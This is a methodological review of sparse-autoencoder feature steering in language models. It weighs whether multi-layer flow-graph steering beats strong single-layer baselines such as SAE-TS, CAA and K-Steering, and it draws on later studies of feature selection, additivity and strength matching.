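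Cumulative and per-layer steering use the same graphs, so comparing them is a better test of whether steering several layers works better than steering one. At a given $r$, though, the cumulative method usually removes more in total. Trying several values of $r$ partly corrects for this difference, since per-layer steering could catch up with a stronger edit. But per-layer steering improved as the edits became stronger, and if it was still improving at the strongest setting, it had not reached its best score. For promotion, an appendix chart likewise shows the best score over all the coefficients tried, so a difference in strength at any one coefficient matters less there than in the methodology test.

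Chalnev and colleagues had already scaled steering vectors by their effect on prediction loss. When they collected data on the effects of different vectors, they scaled each one until it raised the model's loss by 0.5. Scaling the initial set, the per-layer edits and the cumulative edits to the same rise in loss would have shown which one changes the theme most for a given amount of damage.

Another difference is that, for each $r$, the flow-graph methods are represented by their best score across the available layers, while the initial set has no choice of layer if the team steered it as a whole. The highest of 26 noisy scores tends to be high by luck. If all 26 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would still be about two standard errors above the true value. The size of this effect depends on the number of texts behind each score. The preprint of the Feature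 Flow paper shows the main steering results as charts and doesn't state how many texts were generated, whereas Chalnev and colleagues sampled 256 completions at each setting.

This also matters for the claim that flow graphs reduce "hyperparameter sensitivity". The flow-graph scores stayed above the baseline over a range of $r$, which is encouraging, but a method can beat the baseline at every $r$ and still need careful tuning. Each score is from the best layer, and for per-layer steering the best layer changed with $r$. Someone who adjusted the strength without searching for the best layer again might get much worse results than the charted scores. Promotion also has more settings to choose, including the scaling rule, its slope and two similarity thresholds.

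### A stronger single-layer baseline

The promotion features came from a study by Chalnev and colleagues, in which steering with an SAE's decoder direction was a weak method. They compared it with two alternatives at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) steers with the average difference between the model's activations on prompts that show a behaviour and on prompts that do not. Their own method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), chooses a steering vector by the features that appear in the text the steered model writes.

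Their reason for doing this was that a feature's direction often produces something other than what activates the feature. One feature fires on months that follow a day, such as "January" in "1st of January", and adding its direction makes Gemma write the digits of years. SAE-TS starts by measuring such effects. For a given steering vector, the authors generate steered and unsteered texts, pass both back through the unsteered model, and record the average change $y$ in every SAE feature. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear approximation

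$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

where $x$ is the steering vector. Column $M_j$ describes which directions tend to increase feature $j$ in the output, and $b$ captures changes that happen whichever vector they add. To target feature $j$, they steer with

$$\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

rescaled to length 1. The subtraction is meant to cancel the general side effects of steering.

The table gives each method's highest product of behavioral and coherence scores, at its best strength.

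| Task | SAE feature | CAA | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.242 |
| Christian | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| Wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |

SAE-TS edits only one layer, but on average it scored nearly three times as high as the plain decoder direction. Laptev and colleagues compared their flow graphs only with plain feature steering, so their experiments cannot show that multi-layer steering beats good single-layer steering. The two studies' scores are not comparable because the judges followed different instructions.

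The wedding example suggests why cosine similarity may not be the best guide to which features to steer. Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature in the 2-billion-parameter model of the older Gemma 1 and searched by hand for related ones. They found seven with similar decoder directions, including "Parents" and "Siblings", and sixteen with similar effects on the output, including "Bride and groom", "Ceremony" and "Venue". Five features were in both groups. The search was informal and stayed within one layer, but flow graphs also depend on the similarity of decoder directions, and a feature with a similar direction may do little to make the model write about weddings.

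### Why spreading the edits might help

Laptev and colleagues give two explanations for the success of cumulative suppression. They argue that several small adjustments disturb the hidden states less than one large one, and they also suggest that timing helps. Earlier research found that language models often compensate for the removal of part of their computation. If an edit removes the topic early, they suggest, later layers can recover general linguistic information, allowing the model to write normal text about something else.

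They did not test either explanation. The argument for small adjustments depends on the directions of the pushes, since pushes in the same direction add up unless the layers in between react to them. If five pushes of size 2 are at right angles to one another, the total displacement is only $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, but the state has moved by only 2 along each direction. Measuring how far steered hidden states lie from normal ones, at equal levels of suppression, would show whether cumulative steering is gentler.

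The timing explanation fits the finding that strong edits work best in early layers, since an early edit leaves more layers to repair the damage. But self-repair could just as well restore the theme. The prompt still mentions theoretical physics, attention can bring that information forward at any later layer, and in the deletion experiment, targets often survived the loss of their known predecessors. For the explanation to work, later layers would have to repair the grammar more readily than the theme. Tracking both at every layer after an early edit would test this directly.

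### The London feature

Laptev and colleagues also use flow graphs to explain side effects of steering, as with a layer-12 feature for mentions of London. Chalnev and colleagues had found that SAE-TS steered Gemma towards London very well at a strength of 100. Above 160, the texts were almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. In the feature's flow graph, the earlier layers mainly carry fashion themes. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the feature inherited an association with fashion, which strong steering brings out.

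The sample texts offer some support for this. Chalnev and colleagues print four completions for a strength of 100. One is about the fashion scene in New York and another is about portraits in a London gallery, so the association was already visible before the collapse. However, the vector that caused the collapse was one that SAE-TS had built from measured effects on the output, not the direction from which the flow graph starts. Steering with plain SAE features produced no mentions of London even at high strengths. Steering at layer 12 also cannot change the same token's features at layers 0 to 11. The themes of those features can matter only if the vector added at layer 12 still carries them, and a match between decoder directions does not establish that for a different vector.

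The side effect was known before anyone looked at the graph, and a chain of a dozen loosely related descriptions gives many chances to find a theme that fits. A better test would be to choose other features, predict from their early layers what strong steering will produce, and only then generate the text.

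## What later studies of steering imply for the claim

Several later studies are relevant to the claim about flow graphs, but none repeats the steering test of Laptev and colleagues. They used other methods to choose features and other tasks, and one used no SAE. Their results can make parts of the claim more or less plausible, but they cannot confirm or refute it.

### Several layers against one

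Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, steered a small Llama model between debating styles, for example towards citing data and away from reducing an opponent's argument to absurdity. Their method, K-Steering, needs no SAE. They trained a small classifier to recognise styles from hidden states. During generation, they moved each hidden state along the classifier's gradient, the direction that most favours the wanted style over the unwanted one. A language-model judge rated from 0 to 1 how often and how strongly the style changed, and incoherent text counted as a failure.

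K-Steering averaged 0.75 over six pairs of styles when it took one gradient step at every layer. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the average-difference method, averaged 0.78 when applied at every layer. In the closest one-layer test, K-Steering at layer 14 averaged 0.73. K-Steering at every layer scored 0.17 higher than this on one pair and 0.07 lower on another, with small differences on the rest. The one-layer version took three to eight gradient steps instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layers, but it suggests that several steps at one layer can work about as well as one step at every layer.

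In a further test of K-Steering at layer 14, small steps kept improving the score over as many as ten repetitions, while large steps soon made the text incoherent. Many small adjustments may therefore do less harm than one large one, even without extra layers. However, K-Steering recalculates its direction after each step, unlike steering with a fixed decoder direction.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the closest counterpart to flow-graph steering in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They wanted models to answer from a passage in the prompt even when it contradicts what the models learned in training. They too build a graph of features across layers, but they measure the links instead of inferring them from decoder directions. They amplify one candidate feature at a time and record the five features whose activation rises most at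 that layer and at each later one. A feature recorded this way for many candidates counts as a key feature. They then find the layer whose key feature steers best by itself, and steer with the key features of that layer and earlier ones together.

Across three models and two question sets, this method gave the wanted answer 66.8% of the time on average. The best competing method, SpARE, steers a large batch of features that correlate with the behaviour, and it averaged 56.7%. More than half of the difference came from Gemma 2 9B on one question set, where the scores were 75.8% and 43.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score in that case to a poor choice of layers. In the other five cases, the difference averaged 5.6 percentage points.

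Zhang and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, where their method selected only eight features, steering all eight together worked better than steering any one of them. They conclude that steering the earlier layers is necessary. But going from one feature to eight changes the number of features as well as the layers, and may also make the steering stronger. The flow-graph comparison has the same problem. Steering eight features at the key layer alone would have been a more informative test.

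Another result from Zhang and colleagues weakens the case for steering at several layers. For a key feature at layer 28, they looked for the feature with the most similar decoder direction at other layers. Adjacent layers had close matches that also steered well, and both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance. Adding the layer-28 direction itself at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. They infer that the similar features work because they add the same pattern to the residual stream.

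Flow graphs join features by this same kind of similarity. If the layers between two pushes leave them unchanged, two pushes of size 1 with a cosine of 0.9 combine into one of about 1.95. Even at a cosine of 0.5, the cutoff that Laptev and colleagues used for promotion, the total is about 1.73. Promoting a theme through a chain of similar features may therefore differ little from pushing harder at one layer. This argument doesn't apply to suppression, because earlier edits can shrink later ones.

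Zhang and colleagues also used correlation with the behaviour to find useful features further from the key layer. Those features had less similar directions and seemed to activate the key feature through more complex computation. Steering them could have effects that stronger steering at one layer would not. But cosine matching would tend to miss them, just as it missed most of the strong causes that Droste and colleagues found.

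### Do effects at different layers add up?

A flow graph can supply dozens of features, too many to test every combination. This would matter less if a combination's effect were the sum of its features' individual effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this with 16 features from CorrSteer, a method by Cho, Wu and Koshiyama that selects features by correlation. Each feature lies at a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30. Ma and colleagues steered with 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions.

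They fitted an additive model, which gives each feature a fixed effect, to half of the combinations and used it to predict the accuracy of the other half. A second model added a term for each pair of features. Suppose accuracy is 30% without steering, 31% with feature A and 32% with feature B. The additive model predicts 33% for both together. If the real figure is 31%, the pairwise model can account for the difference with an interaction term of -2 points.

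| Model | Variation left unexplained | Rank correlation with measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 64% | 0.59 |
| Pairwise | 39% | 0.78 |

Features that steer well separately may therefore steer poorly together. The experiment tested how predictable combinations are and did not compare steering at 16 layers with steering at one, so it neither supports nor contradicts the advantage of cumulative steering. It suggests that a researcher who wants to prune a flow graph should test features in combination.

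Effects were much closer to additive when Ma and colleagues removed active features at a single layer. The additive model's rank correlation averaged 0.98 over 18 combinations of model and behaviour. This contrast does not isolate the effect of layers, because those experiments also removed features instead of adding them and mostly measured a continuous score instead of accuracy.

In the removal experiments, halving the size of each removal made the effects more nearly additive in eight of nine tests, which gives some support to the preference for small edits when steering through a flow graph. The effects were less additive at early layers than at late ones in eight of nine comparisons. When Laptev and colleagues use scaling rules that reduce the coefficients with depth, the largest coefficients are at early layers, where combined effects may be hardest to predict.

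### Comparing methods at equal strength

The Feature Flow experiments did not match the strength of the interventions they compared. Kaneko and colleagues, whose sparse features learn to predict those of the next layer, show one way to do it. For each method they measure how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities:

$$D(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\alpha)\right]$$

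Here $p_0$ is the distribution without steering, $p_\alpha$ is the distribution at strength $\alpha$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They adjust $\alpha$ until every method reaches the same divergence, 0.05 nats per token in the main comparison. A method that then changes the target behaviour more is more efficient, because the overall disturbance is the same for every method.

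On Gemma 2 2B, steering with ordinary SAEs shifted a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.161 on average, compared with 0.213 for the new features. Across eight models and two tasks, sentiment and truthfulness, the new features produced the largest change in 15 of 16 cases. The ranking stayed the same when the team allowed a smaller or larger disturbance.

All the methods steered at every layer, so the comparison has no one-layer baseline. At each layer, Kaneko and colleagues changed the features whose average activation differed between, say, positive and negative sentences. They didn't steer along a chain from a chosen starting feature. Their result supports training features to take the next layer into account. Such features might make better flow graphs, but Kaneko and colleagues didn't test that.

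### More features or better-chosen ones

The flow-graph methods could change far more features than the initial set contained. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) offer evidence on whether the number of features alone could explain a gain. They observe that an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low on the usual statistical measures. Their method keeps the top-ranked features and fills the remaining places with features that have similar decoder directions, weighted by similarity, while keeping the total number of features the same.

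They describe steering as adding one combined vector at a chosen layer. This separates the choice of features from the number of layers. The success rates below are for making Gemma 2 2B's text less toxic, averaged over four ways of ranking features.

| Features steered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original top-ranked set | 68.6% |
| Ten times as many features | 66.5% |
| Top features plus random candidates | 66.4% |
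| Top features plus similar ones | 69.9% |

Similar features helped a little, but a much larger set did worse than the original. In the main comparison, the gain on the same model and task ranged from 0.02 points with one ranking to 4.2 points with another.

These figures are evidence against the simplest explanation of the Feature Flow result, that any larger set of features would have done better. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. But the figures don't rule that explanation out, because the initial set for suppression in the Feature Flow experiment had only ten features, and almost any relevant addition to such a small set may have helped.

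Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that a few good features can be enough to steer a model. At layers 30 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, some single features beat the full set SpARE selected at the same layer. Their smaller sets also did less damage on questions where the passage and the model's knowledge agreed. Accuracy on these questions averaged 99.6% without steering, and fell to 96.6% with their method and 84.9% with SpARE.

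Cosine similarity is also an imperfect guide to whether two features share a theme. Among the neighbours that Liu and colleagues list, a feature for medical test results has a cosine of 0.44 with one for punctuation that marks pauses, while a feature for strong frustration or anger has a cosine of only 0.20 with one for profanity and strong negative emotions. Some of the descriptions may be wrong, but the examples give reason for caution about low cutoffs, such as the 0.15 that Laptev and colleagues used for MLP and attention features.

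An experiment on images shows how much the effect of steering depends on which features are selected. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort images into 100 categories more accurately. Amplifying every active SAE feature of an image raised accuracy from 63.96% to 68.08%. They prove that this moves the image's vector away from the average image, apart from an error that depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the vector. Accuracy reached 85.40% when they instead used retrieved images with known labels to find the features that separate the right category from the others. But steering with the retrieved images and no SAE reached 84.12%, so most of the further gain came from the labelled examples.

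### SAE steering against prompting and other methods

Beating plain SAE steering is a modest achievement if plain SAE steering is weak. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, suggested that it was. The test asks a model to follow an instruction while steering pushes it to mention a concept, such as baseball. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

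$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than the other approaches, and SAEs performed poorly even against simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench had not used SAEs at their best. They looked for features of Gemma 2 9B that fire often in forum posts with a particular tag and rarely in other posts. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They steered one feature at one layer at a time and chose the strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

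With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, on tags from several forums, but it still trailed prompting. Simpler concepts may explain part of the improvement, since prompting also scored better with the forum tags. Feature selection also seems to account for part of it, because the chosen features beat random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions. A hundred random features performed about as badly as AxBench had reported.

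The selected features scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating alone, so the remaining gap must lie mostly in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful for research than in products. They also found that the judge gave some texts no points for the concept even though they were on or close to the right topic, which is a reason to be careful with any comparison that relies on such a judge.

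SAE steering sometimes outperforms prompting. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it produced the wanted answer 66.8% of the time on average, against 14.2% for the prompting baseline. The test favoured steering, though, because it included only questions on which the model had already ignored the passage in its prompt. Liu and colleagues found that, on Gemma 2 2B, their four standard SAE methods did better than CAA at changing sentiment and reducing toxicity but slightly worse at resolving knowledge conflicts.

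Better feature selection could also change the Feature Flow comparison. Laptev and colleagues picked their initial features by reading descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found some correlation between a feature's interpretability and its usefulness for steering, most clearly in SAEs with few active features. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own tests, that kind of sparsity made little difference. If a few features from a single layer, chosen for their measured effects, can steer nearly as well as LoRA, they are a more demanding baseline for flow graphs than the hand-picked set.
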